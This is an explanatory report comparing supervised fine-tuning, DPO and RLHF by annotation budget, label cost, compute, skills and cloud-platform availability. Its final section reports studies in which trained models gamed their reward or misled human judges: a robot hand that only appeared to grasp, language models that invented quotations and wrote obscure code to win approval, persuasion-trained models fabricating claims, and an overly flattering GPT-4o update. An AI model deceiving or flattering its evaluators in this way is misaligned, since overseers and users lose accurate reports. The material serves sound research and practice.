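A good split sometimes made up for a much smaller budget. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter for demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for demonstrations. The researchers also say that on mathematics even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone. These findings are compatible because, where extra examples add very little accuracy, even a small gain from a better split can match the gain from thousands more examples.

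The advantage of SFT at small budgets is consistent with LIMA's success with 1,000 demonstrations and with experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

### The cold start

Preference training without prior SFT did poorly, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. When DPO was applied directly to the base model, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. With enough preference pairs, the larger models got better at summarization and following instructions, but they improved only modestly at mathematics.

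To see how much SFT would fix it, they kept the total at 10,000 examples and used 0, 100 or 1,000 of them as demonstrations. Giving SFT up to a tenth of the budget improved results on tests like GSM8K by 15% to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually.

They then read 50 answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at each stage of training. In one question, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the correct answer is $104. The table shows the model's answer to this question at each stage and the average length of its 50 answers.

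| Training | Answer about the boots | Average length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200, with no working | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps in the right format, but it subtracts the $5 and gets $94 | 426 |
| 10,000 preference pairs | Numbered lines with the wrong equation, then the same line again and again | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | Clear steps in the right format, and $104 | 446 |

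The solutions in the training data averaged 457 characters. In this example, the model learned how to lay out a solution from the demonstrations, and the preference pairs then helped it get the answer right.

The researchers explain this by DPO's penalty for moving the policy away from its reference model. The base model often answers a mathematics question with a bare number, so writing a worked solution is far from its usual behaviour and is penalised. After a little SFT, the reference model already writes worked solutions. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, improved the mathematics results slightly, as expected under this explanation.

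A second cause may be that both solutions in each pair came from a Llama model that had already been through SFT on 1,000 mathematics demonstrations, so both would usually have shown their working. If the rejected solution was seldom a bare number like the base model's answers, training would have done little to make such answers less common. Pairing a worked solution with the base model's own reply might have been more effective, although somebody would still have had to supply the worked solution.

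Every mathematics budget that included preference pairs also depended on 1,000 demonstrations that the total leaves out, which is twice the entire budget in the 500-example case. SFT alone still did better at that size, so the advice for small budgets looks sound, but the larger budgets slightly understate how much annotation the preference data needed.

All the runs in this study began from base models. An organisation that starts from an instruct model should avoid the worst of the cold start, so the 1,000-example threshold may not apply to it.

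### When the demonstrations are better

On two of the four tasks, the demonstrations were not gold-standard examples. For summarization, they were summaries people wrote under their own Reddit posts, which OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) notes are often poor. For helpfulness, they were the better-rated answers from a preference dataset. Each pair in that dataset contains such an answer plus a worse one, so counting a pair and a demonstration as one example each favours the pairs.

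GPT-4o's judgements on these two tasks could also have favoured preference training if that training made answers longer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Google's comparison of human and AI feedback, the RLHF model's win rate over the SFT model fell from 73% to 61% after the researchers corrected for length. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter asked for concise summaries in their instructions to GPT-4o, which should have limited this bias for summaries, but their instructions for helpfulness had no such requirement.

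The OpenAI book project tested the demonstrations more fairly. The same trained labellers wrote summaries of passages from books, mostly novels, and compared summaries by the model. The researchers also trained a reward model and used reinforcement learning, which the 2025 study left out. They trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a quarter, half or all of the demonstrations. They then continued training the quarter and half models with RLHF, using about as many comparisons as each model had already had demonstrations.

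A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons therefore became more useful per label than demonstrations somewhere above 10,000 labels, rather than around 1,000. Better demonstrations may partly explain the higher threshold, but the model, task and training method also differed.

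The comparisons were also faster to collect. A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 4 to write a summary, or 6.5 in total. Labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage with one another, which spread the reading time over three comparisons and brought the average to 1.8 minutes each. These times give the following totals:

| Training data | Estimated labelling time |
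| --- | --- |
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 hours |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 692 hours |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 hours |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 hours |

In the first two rows, the mixture gave about the same quality for 36% less work. The researchers point out that a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration may carry thousands. But once the model can write a decent summary, it has already learned most of what another demonstration contains, while a comparison concerns differences between summaries that the model actually writes.

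The theoretical paper *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also connects the best split to data quality. In its model of training, noisier labels for the intermediate steps increase the share of compute that should go to reinforcement learning. It offers less support for the rest of the pattern. SFT alone is best at small budgets, as in the experiments, but for a given amount of pretraining, a larger fine-tuning budget moves the best split back towards SFT. The paper divides compute rather than annotation, so the two results don't directly conflict.

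### How exact does the split have to be?

Above about 5,000 examples, an organisation has some room for error in how it splits the budget. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the experiment on the same four tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Besides DPO, they tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several new answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. For 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best score on most tasks.

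Ten percent is a generous allowance. If the best split scores 70%, one that scores 63% also passes, and many organisations would pay a lot for those seven points. Some of the apparent freedom in choosing a split also comes from training that hardly helped. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's helpfulness score rose only from about 2.0 to 2.3, so every split looked nearly as good as the best.

An even split isn't a safe default either. For Llama models, it came within 5% of the best result in only 20% of cases on helpfulness and 40% on instruction following. Wang and colleagues recommend a trial on the smallest model in the same family:

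1. Train the small model with each of the five splits, using the full budget each time.
2. Find the range of splits that come within 5% to 10% of the best score.
3. Use the middle of that range for the large model.

This gave a split that performed within 5% of the large model's best result in 94.3% of cases. But a trial of all five splits needs a full budget of demonstrations and another of pairs, so an organisation would have to buy twice the labels before choosing a split. The procedure saves computing, but it saves annotation only if the trial can use public or synthetic data that resembles the real task. Below 5,000 examples, where many small organisations will be, the results were noisy and the order of the splits kept changing.

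The best split may also depend on whether the model will face unfamiliar requests. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 100 models on problems about DNA, RNA and proteins for *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026). In one task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease. Its accuracy on familiar molecular pathways rose from about 68% after one epoch of SFT to 90% after 16. On unfamiliar pathways, accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs and fell back to 68% by the 32nd.

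Reinforcement learning after SFT raised accuracy on the unfamiliar DNA problems by about five points. Fesser and colleagues found that, with a fixed training budget, brief SFT followed by a larger share of reinforcement learning best balanced performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems. The reward was for task success, not human approval, so this is only indirect evidence about preference data.

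### What does a label cost?

So far, each demonstration has counted the same as each preference pair. Raghavendra and colleagues also compared them by price, using these figures:

| Source of labels | Demonstration | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |

The GPT-4o prices are what the researchers paid for their own mathematics data. The human prices are much less reliable. The range for demonstrations comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which gives the cost of examples in three datasets that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. For each example, annotators write a sentence rather than a full answer to a user. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) gives minimum times of one minute to write an example and 45 seconds to label an existing one. At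 the paper's rate of $15 an hour, these cost $0.25 and $0.19.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates the $0.67 cost of a preference by multiplying Google Cloud's list price of about $0.11 per 50 words by the 304 words in an average post with two summaries. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts.

The times from the book project give a better estimate of the price ratio than the published human prices do. At $15 an hour, a 6.5-minute demonstration costs $1.63 and a 1.8-minute comparison costs $0.45, so a demonstration costs 3.6 times as much as a comparison. With the published human prices, it costs between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much.

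Other published prices for human preferences are higher than $0.67. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports ¥6.3 per pair, or about $0.90, for judgements by three annotators. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, a human preference costs around $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while AI feedback costs less than a cent.

Cheap labels can be bad value if they are inaccurate. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 could compare nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32, but its basic labels on mathematics problems were only 55.55% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. Detecting a weak tendency would take about 81 times as many of these labels as perfect ones, by the earlier formula for labelling noise, 1/(2q − 1)². A multi-stage method raised accuracy to 80%, which cuts the factor to 2.8, and added only ¥0.03 to the average cost per prompt.

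### Spending $6,700

The table shows what an organisation could buy with $6,700 for labels at different prices. Since the companies behind leading models rarely disclose what they pay, the expert row assumes $100 an hour and the labelling times from the book project. "Mixture" means spending a quarter of the money on demonstrations and the rest on preferences.

| Labels and prices (demonstration, preference) | Demonstrations only | Preferences only | Mixture |
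| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, $1.00 and $0.67 | 6,700 | 10,000 | 1,675 and 7,500 |
| Human, $0.50 and $0.67 | 13,400 | 10,000 | 3,350 and 7,500 |
| Expert, $10.83 and $3.00 | 618 | 2,233 | 154 and 1,675 |
| GPT-4o, $0.0023 and $0.0011 | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 728,000 and 4.6 million |

At the prices in the first row, the results of Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter favour the mixture. An organisation using a base model would face the cold-start problem if it bought only preferences. But the mixture could be only slightly better than 6,700 demonstrations, especially in mathematics or if the demonstrations are very good. In the book project, an even mixture and demonstrations alone still performed about equally well at 10,000 labels.

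The researchers also simulated other prices, with demonstrations costing from a fifth to ten times as much as preferences. SFT alone gave the better model only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

At expert prices, the same $6,700 buys 618 demonstrations, which is in the range where SFT alone did best, or a mixture of 1,829 labels, which is just above that range. At the $10 or more per preference that Lambert mentions, it would buy at most 670 preferences. The organisation would do better to buy demonstrations first, because a model trained on them will produce better answers for the experts to compare later.

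With synthetic labels, money hardly limits the choice between demonstrations and preferences. The largest budget in the study, 20,000 examples, would cost $46 as demonstrations or $22 as preferences. Having a person check them costs far more, since one minute at $15 an hour is $0.25, over 100 times the price of a demonstration.

All these calculations leave out the cost of prompts, as the study did. If each prompt costs $2 to write, a demonstration costs $3.00 instead of $1.00, and a preference costs $2.67 instead of $0.67. The $6,700 then buys 2,233 demonstrations or 2,509 preferences, so preferences lose most of their price advantage.

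The shop gets its prompts free from customers, and its staff already write replies as part of their job, so a demonstration takes only the minute or so needed to check an old reply. For a comparison, someone has to read the customer's message and two of the model's replies, which will often take longer. Because demonstrations are cheaper than comparisons, the shop should work through its old emails before it pays anyone to compare replies.

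## What computing power, skills and access to models does each method need?

Most organisations can afford the computing for SFT or DPO on a small model, and one graphics processor (GPU) is enough if they train only a small set of added weights. If they train every weight, classical RLHF takes about twice as much memory as SFT or DPO. It also generates text throughout the run and needs people who can tell whether a rising reward means better answers. With a closed model, an organisation can use only the methods the owner offers. Commercial platforms widely offer SFT, sometimes DPO, and rarely RLHF on a customer's own comparisons.

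### How many models have to fit in memory?

In a common setup, training a model takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the updates. A frozen model takes only 2 bytes per parameter.

SFT keeps one model in memory, the policy. With 8 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, the policy takes 8 × 16 = 128 gigabytes (GB). DPO adds a frozen reference model, which takes another 16 GB. Classical RLHF with PPO also needs a frozen reward model and a value model, which predicts a finished answer's reward from the part written so far. PPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is higher than this estimate. The value model learns throughout the run, so it takes as much memory as the policy.

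The last column below assumes that the organisation trains only adapters, explained after the table.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory, all weights trained | Memory, adapters only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | Policy | None | 128 GB | 17 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB | 17 GB |
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 288 GB | 33 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 160 GB | 33 GB |
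| GRPO with a verifier | Policy | Reference | 144 GB | 17 GB |

Full training needs at least two 80 GB GPUs for SFT or DPO and at least four for PPO. The actual requirement is higher because training also stores intermediate results (activations), which grow with text length and the number of examples processed together. RLHF also requires training a reward model first, in a separate run that is about as demanding as SFT if the two models are the same size.

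Adapter training, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), saves the most memory. It freezes the original weights and adds two thin matrices beside each large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000. If the adapters have 40 million parameters, training them takes 0.64 GB on top of the 16 GB for the frozen model. DPO needs no second copy of the model, since switching the adapter off gives the reference model. If SFT came first, the team merges its changes into the frozen weights before starting DPO. PPO can use one frozen model for the policy, value model and reference model, so only the reward model needs another 16 GB.

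GRPO compares each answer with its group's average reward, so it needs no value model. This saves 128 GB of memory in full training but less than 1 GB with adapters, and the policy has to generate more answers per prompt. DPO teams can make a similar saving by computing the reference model's probabilities once, before training, because the answers in the dataset don't change. RLHF teams can also use reward and value models that are smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter models for both, even with their 175-billion-parameter policy.

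Google Cloud describes adapter training as cheaper and faster, but says full training may work better on highly complex tasks. Adapters also make a model cheaper to run, because many customers can share one copy of the original weights. In *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced pay-per-use access to customized versions of its own Nova models only if they were trained with adapters. A shop with a few hundred messages a day would not want to reserve capacity for a fully trained model.

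### What does generating answers cost?

During SFT, the model can process every token of a demonstration at once because the whole answer is already written. In RLHF, it has to generate its own answer one token at a time. For each token, the GPU reads all 16 GB of the model's weights, which takes an H100, a common data-centre GPU, about 5 milliseconds. A 300-token answer therefore takes at least 1.4 seconds. Generating many answers together lets them share each read of the weights, but the shorter answers can end up waiting for the longest to finish.

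Teams often keep another copy of the policy just to generate answers. AWS's *Proximal policy optimization (PPO)*, a recipe for training Nova, includes this copy, which brings its total to five models, each on its own machine or machines. Training the smallest Nova model takes at least five machines, and the sample configuration for the larger Nova Pro uses 11: six to train the policy, two to generate answers and one for each of the other three models.

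The recipe also has a setting for how many batches of answers the policy writes before the generation copy receives new weights. At 1, every answer comes from the latest policy, but the machines spend more time waiting. Raising it to 16 speeds up the work but makes the answers slightly out of date. AWS recommends starting with 8.

Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it, as SFT does, takes about 6. DPO takes about 8 because it also runs the reference model on each answer. PPO takes about 20 with four models of equal size, because it runs all four and then trains two of them.

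Suppose the shop trains an 8-billion-parameter model twice on 1,000 demonstrations of 350 tokens each, including the prompts. That takes about 3.4 × 10^16 operations, or less than two minutes on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. PPO with the AWS recipe's suggested 520 steps of 160 answers would use 83,200 answers and take a little over three hours at the same length and speed. Generating answers uses the GPU much less efficiently than this, and the shop would probably need several runs to find good settings, but the GPU bill would still be small compared with the cost of staff time.

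The difference in computing power matters more for large models. Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT on the 175-billion-parameter model, 60 for RLHF, and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for a day. RLHF used 12 times as much computing power as SFT, but together they used less than 2% of the amount used for pretraining. The RLHF figure includes extra training on ordinary text, which the researchers mixed in to protect the model's general abilities, so reinforcement learning alone used less.

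That share has since grown at some laboratories. DeepSeek reported a post-training budget for its V3.2 model, released in 2025, of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. This budget covered reasoning and tool use as well as human preferences, so the figure isn't for RLHF alone. An organisation adapting a finished model would need far less.

### Which skills does each method call for?

For SFT, most of the skill goes into producing the demonstrations. The training itself has few settings. On Amazon Bedrock, which manages the machines for the customer, SFT has three main settings, according to AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026). One sets the number of epochs, from one to five, and the other two control the learning rate, which is the size of each update.

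DPO adds one more setting, β. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* recommends a value between 0.01 and 0.5 and advises customers to leave all settings at their defaults for the first run. It warns that a β of zero stops the model from learning. This follows from the DPO formula, in which β multiplies the whole update.

PPO has many more settings, and they affect one another. A stronger KL penalty protects the model's general abilities but limits its improvement on the target task. AWS explains that sudden jumps in the KL divergence usually mean the learning rate is too high, while a flat reward and tiny policy changes suggest that it is too low. The recipe's section on the penalty uses a strength of 0.1, but the complete sample configuration sets both KL terms to zero, so a team that copied the sample unchanged would train with no KL penalty.

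Someone also has to notice when the policy is exploiting the reward, which is the problem behind over-optimisation. In OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, a customer writes a grader that scores the model's answers. OpenAI's guide describes two charts of the average reward. One covers the current training batch and fluctuates because the prompts change. The other covers a fixed set of held-back prompts and is more stable. Both charts use the same grader, so neither can reveal that the grader itself is wrong.

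The guide's example gives half the marks for a correct verdict and half for a good explanation. If the shop split its marks the same way between the right deadline and a friendly tone, a warm reply with the wrong deadline would score 0.5, the same as a curt reply with the right one. Multiplying the two marks would give a reply with the wrong deadline zero, but it would also give zero to an accurate reply with no warmth. A better grader might give marks for tone only if the deadline is correct.

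The AWS recipe makes such mistakes harder to undo. It saves only the final version of the model and can't resume from an earlier point, so the shop would have to run three jobs to compare the model after 100, 300 and 520 steps. Google's reinforcement learning service saves versions at regular intervals.

All the methods need a test that doesn't depend on the training score. OpenAI tells customers to set one up before they fine-tune. The shop could hold back 200 customer messages, have the old and new models answer them, and ask staff to compare the replies without knowing which model wrote each. At two minutes per comparison, this would take nearly seven hours for each version tested. One or two rounds may be enough for SFT, but RLHF needs a check at several points in each run.

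### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

Until recently, a company could hand most of the engineering to OpenAI. Its platform offered SFT and DPO on three GPT-4.1 models, and reinforcement fine-tuning on the reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI also tested each tuned model in 13 safety categories and could block it from use. OpenAI is now closing the platform in stages. The dates below come from its current list of retirements and an earlier version, *Deprecations*.

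| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, with their fine-tuned versions |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shut down, with their fine-tuned versions |

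OpenAI promises that fine-tuned models will work until their base models shut down, but a customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 5 January could use the result for only nine days. In some cases, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for longer access. The October shutdown removed the only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning, more than two months before the platform's official closing date.

Customers can't take a tuned GPT model elsewhere because OpenAI doesn't release its weights. They can keep their training files and use them to train a different model, though preference pairs will be less useful for this than demonstrations.

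### What do the other platforms offer?

Google offers all three kinds of training for Gemini, but on different models. SFT became generally available for three smaller Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash had been on sale since 2 September, and by November Google was already selling several Gemini 4 models. A company that depends on fine-tuning may therefore have to use an older or smaller model than its competitors.

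Customers can also lose access to a tunable model if a provider retires one generation before opening the next to fine-tuning. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models on Vertex*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer was running tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models in production. Those models were scheduled to shut down on 17 June 2026, and no Gemini 3 model was open to SFT at the time of the post. None of the three models in the October release was a Pro model.

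Google's preference tuning is DPO, according to *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends one or two epochs of SFT on the preferred answers first. Google bills for the prompt twice, once for each answer. If the shop's prompt has 300 tokens, including the returns policy, and each reply has 50, a demonstration has 350 tokens and a preference pair is billed as 700.

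For reinforcement learning on Google Cloud, the customer supplies prompts and up to 16 reward functions. These can be exact matches, a Gemini model with a rubric, the customer's own code, or a program at a web address the customer controls. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists only Gemini 3.5 Flash as supported. The service was still in preview when Google added it to its web console in September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). For Gemini 3 and later, using a tuned model costs 1.5 times as much as using the original.

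The fine-tuning methods Amazon offers depend on both the model and the service. Bedrock is the simplest service, while SageMaker gives customers more control. AWS has two pages titled *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI*. The page for the first generation of Nova lists SFT, DPO, reinforcement fine-tuning and PPO, while the page for Nova 2 lists SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning but not DPO or PPO.

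Amazon offers more choice for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In March 2026, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced support for models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, including Qwen and Llama models. Customers can train them with SFT, DPO, or reinforcement learning from a verifier or AI feedback, without managing machines. In February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) announced that Bedrock had added reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-OSS and Qwen models.

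| Service | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | Yes | Preview, on Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Google, open-weight models | Yes, and distillation | Not listed | Not listed |
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes, on Nova | Not listed | Nova 2 Lite and some open-weight models |
| Amazon SageMaker, first Nova models | Yes | Yes | Customer's reward, or PPO with Amazon's reward model |
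| Amazon SageMaker, Nova 2 | Yes | Not listed | Customer's reward |
| Amazon SageMaker, open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Verifier or AI feedback |

In 2025, Microsoft offered SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning on selected OpenAI models through its Azure cloud. It retires fine-tuned models on a different schedule from their base models, and OpenAI's retirement dates may not apply on Azure. Customers should check which methods are available for the exact model they plan to use and when it will be retired.

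None of the services in the table lists a ready-made option for classical RLHF, which fits a reward model to the customer's own comparisons. Google Cloud used to offer RLHF, and its *Tune and distill PaLM models* listed it as a way to tune the text models that came before Gemini. Amazon's PPO recipe is similar, but customers can only choose from Amazon's reward categories, such as general conversation, mathematics or coding, so the shop's preference for a refund offer in the first sentence would not affect the reward.

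The shop could get around this by training a reward model elsewhere and having its own program return that model's scores. Bedrock's reinforcement fine-tuning accepts the customer's own scoring code, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Google's service can send answers to the customer's own program, though the shop would have to convert the scores to a range from −1 to 1. Either platform would then handle generation and policy updates, but the shop would still have to collect the comparisons, train and host the reward model, and watch for over-optimisation.

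With open weights, an organisation can run any of these methods on its own or rented GPUs. Hosted services reduce the engineering to different degrees. Google's service for open-weight models, described in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, supports only SFT and distillation, but customers can export the finished weights and run them elsewhere. Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in 2025, runs the GPUs while customers write the training loop. Customers can therefore do full RLHF without their own cluster, but they still need someone who can write and debug the loop. For the shop, SFT on an exportable open-weight model is the easiest way to get a tuned model that no provider can switch off.

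## Which tasks rule out demonstrations, and which rule out comparisons?

A task rules out demonstrations if nobody available can produce a good answer, and comparisons if nobody can reliably tell which of two answers is better. Both depend on the people, time and information an organisation has, so one team's reviewers may find it easy to compare answers that another team's reviewers can't.

| Can someone produce a good answer? | Can someone tell which is better? | Example | Usable data |
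| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | A reply to a customer | Both, though ranking adds little if there is only one right answer |
| No | Yes | A simulated robot's backflip | Comparisons |
| Yes | No | A difficult program that a reviewer has ten minutes to check | Demonstrations |
| No | No | Mathematics beyond both the writer and the reviewer | Flawed demonstrations, which still have some value |

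A program that checks answers can sometimes replace the human judge, even where people judge badly.

### Easy to judge, hard to produce

The classic case of a task that is hard to demonstrate is the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot. Nobody could easily steer the robot's joints through a flip by hand, but anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, calls the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

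The robot practised, trying to maximise a predicted reward. Meanwhile, a program picked pairs of clips from this practice and showed them to a person, who could choose one, call them equal or skip the pair. At the same time, three reward models kept learning from different samples of all the judgements so far. The program chose the pairs on which these models disagreed most. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless click couldn't count as near-certain evidence.

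About 900 judgements were enough, and they took less than an hour. In that time the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, so the person saw only about 1% of what it did.

This was a favourable case, because falls in a simulator do no damage and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They had no score to measure the result against, so they judged it by watching. The goal could also be written down. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours on a formula that produced a backflip too, though a less elegant one. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a hand-written backflip reward, then used a video of its best attempt as the demonstration for another agent. Demonstrations of a backflip therefore became available once another method had produced a good one.

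The judgements also had to continue during training. In the video game Pong, an agent trained only on early judgements sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Writing tasks are seldom this extreme, but the shop's staff might not be able to write a good advertising jingle and could still pick the better of two. Meta's team moved from demonstrations to comparisons for Llama 2 partly for this reason.

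### One right answer

Suppose the shop wants a model to sort messages into five categories: refunds, repairs, deliveries, order changes and everything else. An employee can produce a demonstration by clicking the right category. That click implies four comparisons, since the right category is better than each of the others. Asking the employee to compare two categories would give less information, and none if both were wrong.

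SFT makes every answer except the demonstrated one less likely, which does no harm when all the others are wrong. Wrong answers can still help in training, as Hamdan and Yuret found with plausible wrong options in science questions. But a script can generate them from the correct labels, so nobody has to rank answers.

Fixed formats are similar, because an answer either fits the format or doesn't. If the model has to return its answer as JSON, a standard format for structured data, a program can check it against a template. Many services can also force the output to fit the template without training. But the content may still be open to judgement. If the JSON contains a category and a draft reply, comparisons could improve the reply but would add little to the category.

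### When people can't tell which answer is right

OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem in 2017 when they tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The person judging the clips rewarded what looked like a grasp, so the hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the object.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in text. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning, on 250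 questions per task.

For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which imitated how students checked code.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
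| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. One of its wrong programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

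In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found serious faults in the reading experiment. The training program cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

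When Chandna and colleagues used the full stories, a newer Llama model and written-out reasoning, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not rerun the human study. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault, as about a third of its problems were cut short.

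The human error rates still show how badly people can judge a model that has learned to persuade them, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real, and say that commercial systems trained on users' feedback have misled people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

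In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs. In one test with a stubborn listener, the models made about one fabricated claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 training steps. RLHF doesn't normally reward persuasion so directly, but it comes close when raters can't check the facts.

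### Helping people judge

Adding raters is the obvious remedy, and it works when their mistakes are random. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how consistently people rated the same material, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. For text, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.24. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

reliability = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

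Here ρ is the reliability of one rater. Four raters reach about 0.56 and nine about 0.74.

Adding raters makes the labels less accurate if most people would accept the same wrong answer. If each rater has a 65% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, about the rate in the reading task, a majority of nine independent raters would accept it 83% of the time. The raters would agree quite often, so an organisation that checked only their agreement would think the labels were good.

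It is better to make the error easier to see. For the robot hand, OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene so people could judge depth. In the reading task, the correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so some of the difficulty came from having too little time.

Splitting a task into steps can help when nobody has time to check the whole answer. OpenAI's book-summarising project had a model summarise short passages, then combine those summaries into shorter ones. A labeller could judge each step without reading the whole book.

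Wen and colleagues write that a model can help the judge by writing a critique that points out possible errors, generating test cases for a program, or arguing against another model in a debate. Test cases would have helped the students, who wrote only two or three simple ones per program in a pilot study. But Wen and colleagues note that most researchers had not tried these aids on subtle, misleading errors. Saunders and colleagues, who studied critiques in 2022, were an exception. A critique can also be wrong, and someone who can't check the answer may not be able to check the critique.

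As a much simpler aid, the shop can show the returns policy beside every pair of replies and include it in the reward model's input.

### Do the same difficulties spoil demonstrations?

A short time limit on judging doesn't affect demonstrations if the people writing them had more time. The programming benchmark came with correct solutions, so the researchers had good data for SFT even though the students often misjudged programs.

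Missing information can affect both demonstrations and comparisons. Chandna and colleagues found that the SFT model for the reading task chose answer B 88.5% of the time before any reinforcement learning, and they suspect this happened because the stories had been shortened. A lack of expertise also affects both, since someone who doesn't understand a subject will write bad answers and may prefer bad ones.

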